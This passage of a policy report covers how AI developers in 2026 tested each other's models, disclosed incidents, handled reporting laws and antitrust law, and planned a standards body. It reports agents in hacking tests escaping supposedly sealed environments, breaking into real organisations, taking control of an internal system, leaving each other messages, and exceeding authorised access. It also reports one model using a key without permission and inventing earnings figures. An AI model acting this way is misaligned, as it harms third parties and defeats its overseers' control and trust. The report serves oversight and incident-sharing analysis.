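| Release of raw transcripts | Readers can find grading errors | Transcripts expose the tests and some dangerous answers |

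A shared protocol would help most with differences in set-up. OpenAI said that common testing software would make later exercises easier. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has since proposed an industry-funded body to test models before release. A protocol would need to let each developer choose the format that suits its model, or it would repeat the problem with Anthropic's software. It should also require developers to list their tests in advance and report every result, which would stop them from publishing only the best five out of 20.

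An outside evaluator is the best answer to doubts about motive. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, by Bucknall and Trager, suggests giving researchers the minimum access their work requires, through an API. Repeating the 2025 tests would require the same relaxed filters, because an evaluator with ordinary access might be testing the filters instead of the model. The evaluator also needs funding, and one that depends on a developer for money or access has reason to soften its criticism.

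A full release of transcripts would be hard to use and sometimes unsafe. Anthropic's misuse scores come from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns, or some 52,000 turns in total. Some contain instructions for weapons and drugs, which Anthropic rightly removed from its report. The release would also reveal the test questions, and readers still wouldn't see tests that a company had run but left out.

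A sample would give most of the benefit. If an outside evaluator regraded 300 randomly chosen conversations and found that the automatic grader got 10% of them wrong, the true error rate would probably be within about 3.5 points of that. The tested company could read the same sample and object to anything unfair. This would have taken OpenAI and Anthropic very little effort, and readers would have known how far to trust the scores.

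Bowman and colleagues prefer to publish the tests so that anyone can run them. Anthropic was already releasing several when the reports came out. Publication spreads good tests to far more developers than a deal between two companies could. It works less well for tests that lose their value once models have trained on them, and rivals might do better to exchange those privately.

### Musk's proposal

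It isn't clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic repeated their exchange in 2026. Anthropic had said it expected such exercises to remain a small part of its testing, because they take a lot of organising and require experience with unfamiliar models. Companies can also test rivals' models without an agreement. In later work that Anthropic published, researchers from its fellowship programme and from Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, wrote over 300,000 scenarios to compare models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Such studies can use released models, but testers don't get relaxed filters or early access.

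Mutual testing had evidently not become normal practice by 14 September 2026, when Elon Musk proposed it at a conference in Los Angeles. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reports that he wanted xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies to test one another's models before release. Each company would run its safety tests on all the others' models, according to ABC Color's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* (2026). Musk compared the present system to marking one's own homework. He admitted that his plan wasn't perfect but said it would be far more likely than the present system to find problems. His rivals hadn't agreed to it.

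He is probably right about finding problems. With nine companies, eight rivals would test each model. If each rival had a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw and they searched independently, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of them found it. Their tests would overlap in practice, so the chance would be lower, but it should still be well above 30%.

False alarms would multiply in the same way. If each of the eight had a 5% chance of raising one, about a third of all models would face at least one false alarm before launch. Some might be deliberate, because a company about to release a competing product would profit from delaying a rival's. Ziv's argument applies to warnings as much as to boasts. A neutral party would have to decide which alarms justified a delay.

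Testing before release also sacrifices far more exclusivity value than the 2025 exchange did, because that value is highest just before a launch, and OpenAI and Anthropic had opened models that the public could already use. If nine companies each tested all the others' models, they would need 72 separate arrangements, each with its own engineers, who would return to their own laboratories afterwards. If its models were behind the leaders' models, Musk's company had less to lose than the leaders did, because it would learn more than it revealed.

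Including the Chinese companies would be harder still, because a thorough safety test collects thousands of long answers, as distillation does, and with weaker filters than usual. The American companies would be giving suspected copiers better access than the copiers had obtained on their own. According to Digi24's *Companiile americane și chineze de IA, față în față*, Musk thought that China would probably agree and that the plan could start quickly.

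Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had suggested two days earlier that independent evaluators should work inside the laboratories. Combining the two ideas would avoid several of these difficulties. Rivals could write the tests, and an evaluator with no model to sell could run them before launch, using one of the methods for keeping both the model and the questions secret. The evaluator would tell the developer about any failure at once and give the rivals the results after release. The rivals could not follow up an odd answer with a better question until the model went on sale, and testers often find the worst problems that way.

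## The agent incidents of 2026: what developers disclosed, to whom and when

An evaluator with no model to sell can work for several rivals at once, so a mistake in its tests can affect all of them. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that AI agents had broken into real organisations during tests of the agents' hacking skills. All four had incidents in tests run by the same contractor, Irregular, and OpenAI had a more serious one in its own tests. The four companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so they already had a private channel for warning each other.

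### Who heard, and when

In the table, "no date" means the company or Irregular says something happened but doesn't say when. "No mention" means their public accounts don't include it.

| Developer and victim | Event | Developer knew | Victim heard | Authorities heard | Public heard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Found it itself; learned the source on 20 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 21 July |
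| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, except one that Anthropic couldn't reach | No mention | 30 July |
| OpenAI: a website, in an Irregular test | No date | 29 July | No date | No mention | 4 August |
| Meta: one company | No date | Probably late July | No date | No mention | 5 August |
| Google: three companies | May | Late July | No date | No date | 18 September |

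In June, an agent reached the Australian government's portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, without permission. The government learned of it only in September.

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, detected the July intrusion itself. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it and that it had gone to law enforcement. It did not yet know whose agent it was. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, and on 17 July it asked whether its own data were affected, according to the technical report it published in August. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents misbehaving in one of its tests, and the next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced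 two of those credentials after the attack. Both companies had been investigating the same event, Hugging Face as the target and OpenAI as the operator of the agents. OpenAI's account of its response mentions a software supplier, several outside experts and Hugging Face, but no authority or rival developer.

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July because of OpenAI's announcement. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it went through 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into outside systems. In the worst case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Neither of the two victims Anthropic reached had noticed anything. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the victims. A later, much wider search found four models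 that had reached the open internet, all in tests built by one partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

Meta disclosed much less. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported the case, citing unnamed sources who said the model had also changed the victim's internal systems. Meta confirmed the case after that report, in a statement that Huo's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (2026) called "very brief and vague". Meta hasn't said when the break-in happened or when it found out. The table's "probably late July" is based on Irregular's statement that it told all the relevant developers then.

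Google said nothing publicly for about seven weeks after Irregular told it that Gemini had hacked three companies during a cybersecurity test, until the Wall Street Journal published the story. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real company. Google saw no need to announce the incident because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* quotes a spokesperson as saying that Google had notified authorities, but there is no public record of which ones or when.

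### Did one developer's warning reach the others?

Irregular had invented a company for its agents to attack, but the company's name matched a real website. The test was supposed to be sealed off from the internet but wasn't. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that models from several of its customers targeted the same real site. If anyone had noticed the first break-in, Irregular could have switched off the scenario for every customer that day and prevented the later attacks on the site.

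Irregular traces the problem to this one scenario, while Anthropic describes three. They may be counting differently, since all three involved unintended internet access.

There is no sign that any developer withheld a warning in April or May; apparently nobody had noticed the incidents yet. Irregular says such incidents happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. The logs of a hacking test are also full of intended attacks, which makes an unintended one hard to spot.

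Once somebody looked, the news travelled fast:

1. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.
2. On 23 July Anthropic started its search, and by the next day it had found its three incidents.
3. On 27 July Anthropic told Irregular.
4. On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had done something similar in its tests.
5. By the end of July Irregular had told the other affected developers.

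OpenAI asked for nothing in return when it announced the first break-in by its models, but it got valuable information back. Eight days later it learned of a second break-in, which it might have discovered much later if it had kept the first one quiet.

The warning went through a public announcement and a shared contractor. No public evidence suggests that the Forum's members also used their private channel, although they might have done so without saying so publicly. The agreement would have allowed it, since the capabilities of concern it covers include cyberattacks and autonomous action.

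A contractor is well placed to act as an intermediary because it knows which other customers use the same test, but it also depends on those customers for business. Irregular held back its public account until its customers had spoken, out of respect for their processes. It now wants clearer ways for organisations to share information, with a framework agreed in advance for sensitive evidence such as transcripts. That seems wise, because it would avoid having to negotiate confidentiality terms during an emergency.

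On 25 July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, began a test in which it deliberately gave agents internet access. Some of them went beyond what it had authorised. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI noticed on 28 July and contained the problem within about an hour, but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August, six days later. Two of the 19 events involved an OpenAI model, and the rest involved another developer's. In one of those two, OpenAI's model used a credential that the other developer's agent had left in public view. It is hard for a developer to prevent such an accident unless someone tells it what its rival's agents have been doing.

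### What an earlier warning would have been worth

Around 26 May, an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving each other messages and getting onto the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw on 6 July and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

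If OpenAI had told its rivals on 26 May, and Anthropic had reacted as quickly as it did in July, Anthropic would have found its earliest incidents 56 days sooner. With a warning on 5 July, it would have found them 16 days sooner. In that time, the victims could have replaced stolen credentials and fixed the weaknesses that let the agents in. Developers could also have stopped any later break-ins, though the published dates don't show how many there were. Even a warning on 26 May would have come too late to prevent Anthropic's April incidents and perhaps Google's in May.

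These figures are probably too generous. Anthropic searched its records after a rival's agents had attacked a well-known company, and a quiet note about agents leaving messages might not have prompted anyone to read 141,006 runs. OpenAI might never have written that note, either. It says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the messages in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. A company can't share a warning that its own staff haven't recognised as one, so better reporting inside each developer has to come first.

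OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents also had different causes. OpenAI's agents exploited unknown flaws to escape a closed environment, while Anthropic's went through a connection that somebody had left open. OpenAI's technical fix wouldn't have helped Anthropic, but Anthropic did benefit from the general lesson that agents in a supposedly sealed test may be on the internet. OpenAI could have shared that lesson in a sentence without exposing any of its methods.

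### What a developer loses by speaking up

One view holds that an incident at any developer damages trust in all of them, so each has an interest in helping the others avoid one. Some evidence supports this. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders asked AI companies in general to suspend development after OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures. The press also covered the cases as a single series. Later disclosures may be less damaging to the developer than the first, and Meta could describe its own incident as similar to those at other companies.

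The opposite view is that an incident sends customers to the developer's rivals and exposes it to legal action. A group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face breach, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). OpenAI's outside lawyers retained some of the technical experts who investigated the breach, a common arrangement when a company expects litigation and wants to keep some findings confidential. Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing, then listed four ways its own incidents differed, most of which favored Anthropic. Google stressed that its model had stopped by itself. Companies would be unlikely to draw these distinctions if they thought customers blamed the whole industry equally.

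There seems to be no published figure for the business any of them lost, so the size of the second effect is a guess. But both effects are plausible, and they depend on different audiences. Customers, investigators and people who might sue react to what becomes public. A developer can protect the industry's reputation by telling only the firms that could repeat its mistake. In the terms used for the nuclear plants, a private warning has most of the benefit of a public one and causes less embarrassment.

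Private warnings can leak, however. Suppose publishing an incident would cost a developer $30 million in lost business and legal bills, and being exposed first by a newspaper would cost it $50 million. Keeping quiet then costs less on average if the chance of exposure is below 60% (30/50). Suppose also that each outside organisation that knows about the incident has a 10% chance of leaking it.

| Who knows, besides the developer | Chance of a leak | Cheaper choice |
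| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0% | Keep quiet |
| Three victims, a contractor and an authority | 41% | Keep quiet |
| The same five and five rival developers | 65% | Publish |

A developer that wants to keep an incident out of the news therefore has a reason not to tell its rivals, even if it trusts each of them fairly well. Once it has told them, it has little reason not to publish. This is good for the public but discourages confidential exchange. It also suggests that the Forum would hear of more incidents if members could report them anonymously, because a leak would then do less damage, though anonymity is difficult with only six members.

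Google's experience gives other developers a reason to reconsider whether staying silent limits public attention. Sabin points out that by September, Google was one of the few major developers that hadn't disclosed a case of this kind. It then had to explain both the break-ins and its silence. If Google had disclosed its incidents in early August, they would probably have attracted less attention than they did on their own.

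### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. The messages that OpenAI's agents left each other in May were near misses, and the same behaviour later helped agents attack Hugging Face. Developers can learn from a near miss before similar behaviour causes harm, and they have no victim's identity to protect.

Near misses are also more common than disasters, so a developer can learn from them sooner. Anthropic found about one break-in per 23,500 runs. At that rate, a developer that had carried out 10,000 runs would have a 35% chance of finding at least one in its records, and four such developers pooling their records would have an 82% chance. If near misses with the same cause are ten times as common, a single developer would have a 99% chance of finding at least one without pooling records. These figures are rough because the real cases weren't independent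 (four of Anthropic's six runs hit the same company), but the advantage of looking for near misses is large.

Records of near misses are the easiest to withhold, for much the same reasons. The victim of a break-in may notice it, as Hugging Face did, or a contractor may tell its other customers, but a near miss may leave no trace outside the developer's own logs. The first row of the table above then applies, and the developer loses nothing by staying silent.

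In September OpenAI promised to publish cases of AI misalignment. Any employee can now flag a suspected case, and senior safety staff decide whether to investigate. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. Bigger investigations can take longer, particularly if they involve other organisations. An incident need not have caused harm or be part of a pattern, according to AFP's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026).

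OpenAI published six cases on 16 September. It had discovered several of them 114 days earlier, on 25 May, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, and the most recent 38 days earlier. In one case, a model used an access key without permission and then made up earnings figures it couldn't find for a user. Another case concerned the agents' messages. With faster disclosure, other developers could have learned sooner from each case what to look for in their own logs. OpenAI itself gives helping them do this as a reason for publishing.

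The new process is an improvement, though outsiders can't see the cases that employees flag but managers decide not to publish. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to look open, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Rivals can read the published cases without sharing anything in return. OpenAI evidently thinks this is worthwhile, perhaps because it gained so much from Anthropic's search in July, or because its reputation had more to recover.

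A private exchange could add details that a company wouldn't publish, such as how long its staff took to notice an incident and which monitoring tools failed. Members should also report how many runs they searched. If two developers' agents misbehave equally often and one developer finds six cases in 141,006 runs, the other will probably find none in 5,000. Anyone who compared only the number of cases would conclude that the developer that searched fewer runs was safer. Anthropic gave both the number of cases and the number of runs in July, and others could easily do the same.

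### How reporting laws affect sharing

Governments can compel a developer to report some incidents, but most of the 2026 cases probably fall below the legal thresholds or close to them. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape its controls can also count, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely and the developer wasn't running a test meant to provoke such behaviour. Lawyers could argue about whether the Hugging Face attack met that description.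 The state keeps the reports confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether anybody filed one.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. These include harm to people's health, to property and to critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

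These deadlines start when the developer knows about the incident. OpenAI went public one day after it linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic six days after it found its incidents, so the deadlines would hardly have sped up either disclosure. Anthropic's longer delay was in detection. It took nearly three months to notice its first break-in, and a law requiring prompt reports would not shorten that delay unless it also required developers to search their logs. Deadlines would matter more in cases like Google's, where the developer knew for weeks and kept quiet.

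Australia now plans its own reporting duty. If developers had been required to promptly tell the owner of any affected system, the government would have had to be told about the Medicare portal case, however mild the harm, because it owns the portal.

The Frontier Model Forum fears that taking part in an exchange can itself trigger a duty to report. If so, reporting laws can discourage voluntary sharing. Suppose a developer loses 1 unit of value by sharing a near miss and gets information worth 3 units in return. If sharing might also set off an official investigation that would leave it 12 units worse off, it will keep quiet once the chance of an investigation exceeds about 17%. Neither the authority nor the other developers will then learn of the near miss.

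A strict duty to report can also make companies reluctant to act on a rival's warning. A developer that searches its own logs may find something it has to report, and it can stay within the law by ignoring the warning. Anthropic's search in July created work, bad publicity and possibly legal risk that it could have avoided by not looking. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by treating developers more leniently when they find and report their own incidents, similar to how the American aviation regulator treats pilots.

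The Forum also objects that broad rules can produce so many trivial reports that serious ones are missed, and that short deadlines make reports unreliable if companies must explain the cause before they know it. The second problem is easy to fix, since the law can require a brief notice first and an explanation later. This sequence worked well enough when OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July and published its full technical report more than a month later.

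In some ways, mandatory reporting should make sharing easier. A developer that has to tell the government anyway has less secrecy to protect, and its lawyers have less reason to object to telling rivals. An authority could also pass on the lesson without naming the developer, but it would have to do so quickly. California plans to publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027, while Irregular's warning reached OpenAI within two days.

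The fairest rule is that a developer's duty to report an incident depends on how serious it was, whether or not the developer has shared it with rivals. The Forum's position is compatible with the idea that sharing a near miss creates no duty to report it. But its members would also have to accept that sharing a serious incident does not remove the duty to report it. Otherwise, they could use a confidential exchange to settle serious incidents among themselves.

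For incident reporting to work, developers and governments need to agree on what separates an incident from a near miss. OpenAI says that no industry-wide standard exists and that it wants to develop criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. It is also working on proposals for reporting to the US government, and the joint standards body it is planning with Google and Anthropic may write rules too. The events of 26 May would be a good test for any draft. Nobody is known to have been harmed, but agents had gained internet access against their developer's wishes, and six weeks later other agents used that kind of access to attack a real company.

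## Antitrust law and the plan for a joint standards body

OpenAI wants rival developers to agree on what counts as an incident, and the Forum's members want to warn each other about outsiders who copy their models. In both cases, competitors would discuss their business with each other, which raises concerns under competition law. A developer's lawyers may therefore stop an exchange that would benefit both sides.

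### How competition law judges an exchange

The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts apply it in two ways. They condemn a few kinds of agreement outright (per se), such as agreements to fix prices or divide up markets, without considering any claimed benefits. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

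Courts normally judge information exchanges under the rule of reason, unless they form part of a plan to fix prices or output. Two Supreme Court cases show what courts look for. Hardwood producers sent their trade association detailed reports of individual sales, which the association circulated with warnings against overproduction. The Court found this illegal in 1921. In 1925, it allowed makers of maple flooring to share average costs and statistics on past sales.

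Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU forbids agreements and looser coordination whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Authorities needn't prove an effect if the object is anticompetitive. Companies can still defend a restriction if it improves products or technology, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. In a 2009 case about Dutch mobile phone operators, the EU's highest court held that a single meeting can be enough to break the rule. A developer that hears a rival's plans in Europe therefore has reason to object immediately.

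Developers can't assume that a court will accept safety as an excuse. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites an American engineers' association that banned competitive bidding because it thought low prices would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that argument as an attack on the Sherman Act itself. Developers would probably also fail if they argued that competition in AI is too dangerous. They could more safely argue that a shared warning gives customers a better product, because the rule of reason recognises that kind of benefit.

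### From a known attack to a release date

The grades below are a rough application of these principles, and the details of an exchange could change any of them.

| Information | What a rival could do with it | Legal risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A known attack and its repair | Fix its own model | Low |
| A test method | Test its own model | Low |
| An account of a near miss, without product details | Search its own logs | Low |
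| Test results for a released model | Learn little that it couldn't learn by paying for access | Fairly low |
| Accounts suspected of copying | Watch them, or agree with others to ban them | Moderate |
| Test results for an unreleased model | Guess what is coming and when | Moderate to high |
| Release dates and training plans | Postpone its own launch or keep its prices up | High |
| An agreement to delay releases | Stop competing for a while | Highest, because a court might condemn it outright |

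How developers respond to shared information matters as much as the information itself. If Anthropic reports a suspicious account and Google decides on its own to close it, Google is applying its own rules, but if all the developers agree to close it, the customer can complain of a boycott.

Sharing release dates is risky even if nobody mentions prices. Suppose a developer charges $10 for a fixed amount of use and plans to cut this to $6 in March, when it expects a rival's new model. If the rival privately says that its model won't be ready until June, the developer can delay the cut by three months. At 20 million sales a month, its customers would pay an extra $240 million.

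Felstead regards a joint pause as the most valuable form of cooperation and the one with the most legal risk. In a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and tells the others, which stop work on similar models until the danger is under control. If each developer decides for itself to pause, under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A contract to pause could count as a limit on output, which courts usually condemn outright. If each developer hires the same auditor, the risk falls between these two. The parts of a contract that would make a pause work, such as inspections and penalties, would also help to prove that the developers had an agreement.

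But reporting the failed test doesn't require a pause. A developer could share the test and a short description of the danger, and leave each rival to decide what to do.

### The usual precautions

Lawyers usually start by listing the permitted subjects, and the Forum's agreement already includes such a list. A lawyer then attends the meetings and stops any conversation that goes beyond it. Mondaq adds that companies should keep making their own business decisions and consider whether the arrangement unfairly excludes anyone. Keeping membership small to prevent leaks can therefore create a legal problem.

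An intermediary can remove names and product details, combine several firms' data, or hold the data back until they are out of date. American regulators once said they wouldn't normally challenge a survey of health care prices or wages if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and at least five providers contributed to each figure, with none accounting for more than a quarter of it. They withdrew this rule in 2023, but it still gives a fair idea of what makes an exchange look harmless.

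The Forum's six members could only just meet the condition on the number of participants. The three-month delay would make a warning about an attack nearly useless, so the sensible solution is to delay only the sensitive information. An intermediary could pass on a working attack the same day and withhold the name of the new model it first worked on until after that model's launch.

Having counsel check everything also takes time. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that lengthy reviews can deter busy researchers from asking for permission, and that small companies have fewer lawyers. Approving whole categories in advance would help with both problems.

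### What American law offers now

In 2000 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, over the dissent of Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC. They have since asked for public comments on a replacement, but don't appear to have issued one by early December 2026. The old guidelines would have given the leading developers only limited assurance, because the main safe zone covered competitors with a combined market share of no more than 20%, and the Forum's members almost certainly have more than that.

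A company can ask the Department of Justice to review a specific plan. Mondaq reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust work, said any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". But Just Security notes that formal reviews often take months, which is far too slow for responding to a jailbreak.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. Venturers that notify the authorities also face only actual damages if they lose an antitrust suit, instead of the usual triple damages. Suppose taking part in a joint project is worth $3 million to a developer, and a court might find that the project had cost customers $100 million. The developer would stay out if it thought the chance of losing was above 1% with triple damages, but could accept a chance of up to 3% with actual damages.

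The act excludes limits on output, so it wouldn't protect a pause. It also excludes exchanges of prices, costs and marketing plans that the venture doesn't need. Just Security considers it of little use for AI security because researchers often need to work together informally and at short notice. That seems right for emergencies, but a long-term project to build shared tests could well qualify.

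The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives stronger protection by exempting companies from antitrust law when they share cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. In 2014, the two agencies had declared that antitrust law was no obstacle to legitimate sharing of this kind, but their statement couldn't stop customers or state governments from suing. Congress passed the act 20 months later.

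The act protects exchanges of information about ways to defeat a security control, which it defines as a control that protects a computer system or its data. This probably includes a hidden instruction that tricks an AI agent into leaking a customer's files, but probably not a jailbreak that makes a model explain how to produce a nerve agent, because the jailbreak harms neither the system nor its data. The act also expressly denies protection to exchanges of customer lists and future competitive plans.

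Experts disagree about how far the cyber information-sharing law applies to AI. Felstead sees some merit in applying it to AI safety research, while Just Security says that it doesn't cover the current risks. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the law's definitions could cover much of what is needed for AI, but that Congress should add terms such as "distillation".

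In early December 2026, the act was in force but due to expire on 11 December. It was first due to expire on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since passed only short extensions. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports two periods when the act was not in force. The House's version of the annual defence bill would extend it through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Senator Rand Paul has blocked a long extension because he wants to attach a ban on government pressure over what people post on social media.

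On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first step towards a vote on government funding, possibly combined with the defence bill. The parties were still negotiating (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Congress had extended the act through funding bills before, so another short extension was quite likely, but companies couldn't count on it.

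### Do developers need an exemption?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that frontier developers could coordinate on safety standards. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said no waiver was needed. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Ferguson was "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, meaning that the leading developers might be trying to keep competitors out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, shared this suspicion.

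Felstead argues for clearer rules because a company may avoid a legal exchange for fear of a lawsuit. Even a company that wins could spend years in court, facing class actions and state attorneys general who needn't follow federal policy. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often blame their companies' lawyers for the lack of cooperation. The Forum's director told Congress that antitrust concerns had kept members from discussing how to counter distillation.

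This evidence comes mostly from people who want the law changed. The Just Security article discloses that its authors' organisation contributed to a bill on the subject. Its claim that American companies aren't working together against distillation is too strong, since three of them were reportedly sharing information to detect it by April. Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested only each other's released models because they feared regulators, but each also had an obvious commercial reason to keep its unreleased models away from a competitor.

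Critics of a waiver include officials from both parties. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust work before Woodward, said that legitimate work on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, thought existing laws could deal with dangerous products. Miller, a practising lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to coordinate than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further and call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

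Much of the argument confuses a request for permission to exchange warnings with a request for permission to slow down together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. A slowdown would delay new products for customers, and could protect the leaders from challengers if the challengers had to slow down as well. Sharing a warning about a jailbreak has neither effect. Kanter and Felstead might well agree that exchanging such warnings is legal, and differ only on whether cautious lawyers will allow it without a written assurance.

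The uncertain status of the 2015 act offers a little evidence on that point. Daniel has not seen much change in sharing since the act lost its long-term authority, but he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new groups from starting. If he is right, legal doubt is more likely to prevent new exchanges than to end existing ones. This is one person's impression, but it would explain why the Forum's members still share while companies outside it have no comparable exchange.

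A bill from July 2026, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would allow both sharing and coordinated delays. It has sponsors from both parties, and Just Security describes its main conditions:

- The work must address a listed risk, such as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, or copying by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran.
- A company that is sued must prove that it acted in good faith and only to reduce that risk.
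- It must have internal controls that limit other uses of what it receives.
- It must notify the Department of Justice before joining a coordinated delay.

Congress would do better to separate the two parts. The protection for sharing closely follows the 2015 act and would do customers very little harm. The protection for delays raises the concern that Ferguson and Gomez describe, and a notice to the Department of Justice doesn't give customers much say.

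For now, companies have to judge the risk themselves. Woodward's offer of a meeting is friendly, but Ferguson has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A company under investigation is unlikely to try new forms of cooperation. The dispute was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether an exemption was necessary.

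### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 15 September OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most other details come from a report in The Information, which cites unnamed people. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises that report and later ones. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would write rules on how developers test models before launch, how they report incidents, and who may act as an outside auditor.

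The three companies modelled the plan on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. But FINRA has powers that the new body may lack. Brokers who deal with the public must normally join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. The AI companies reportedly wanted federal oversight too, until a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. They now plan to go ahead without that oversight, and nobody has explained how the body would enforce its standards.

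The lack of oversight also weakens the body's legal position. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled that stock exchanges couldn't be sued under antitrust law for fixing commissions, because a federal agency supervised the rates. A private body of AI developers would have no such immunity. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives standards organisations some protection, but only if their procedures are open and balanced and include a right of appeal, and this protection doesn't extend to the companies that take part.

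Companies can use standards against competitors. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the pipe that holds electrical wiring, recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit. They won 394 to 390. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the steel companies could be held liable.

An AI standard could favour the leaders even without any such scheme. A $5 million audit would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but 5% for one that earns $100 million. The body could charge according to company size, as the nuclear industry's institute does, and require less testing for less capable models.

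It isn't clear who besides the three founders could join or vote. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Forum but are not among the reported founders. If the founders alone wrote the rules for incident reports, other developers would have good reason to distrust even sensible rules. Outside directors and votes for smaller developers would make the body more credible and legally safer.

There is no public sign that the authority had begun work by early December 2026. The Information's sources expected it to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. Other projects with similar aims were further along, which may give the impression that the authority already existed.

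| Project | Who is behind it | Position in early December 2026 |
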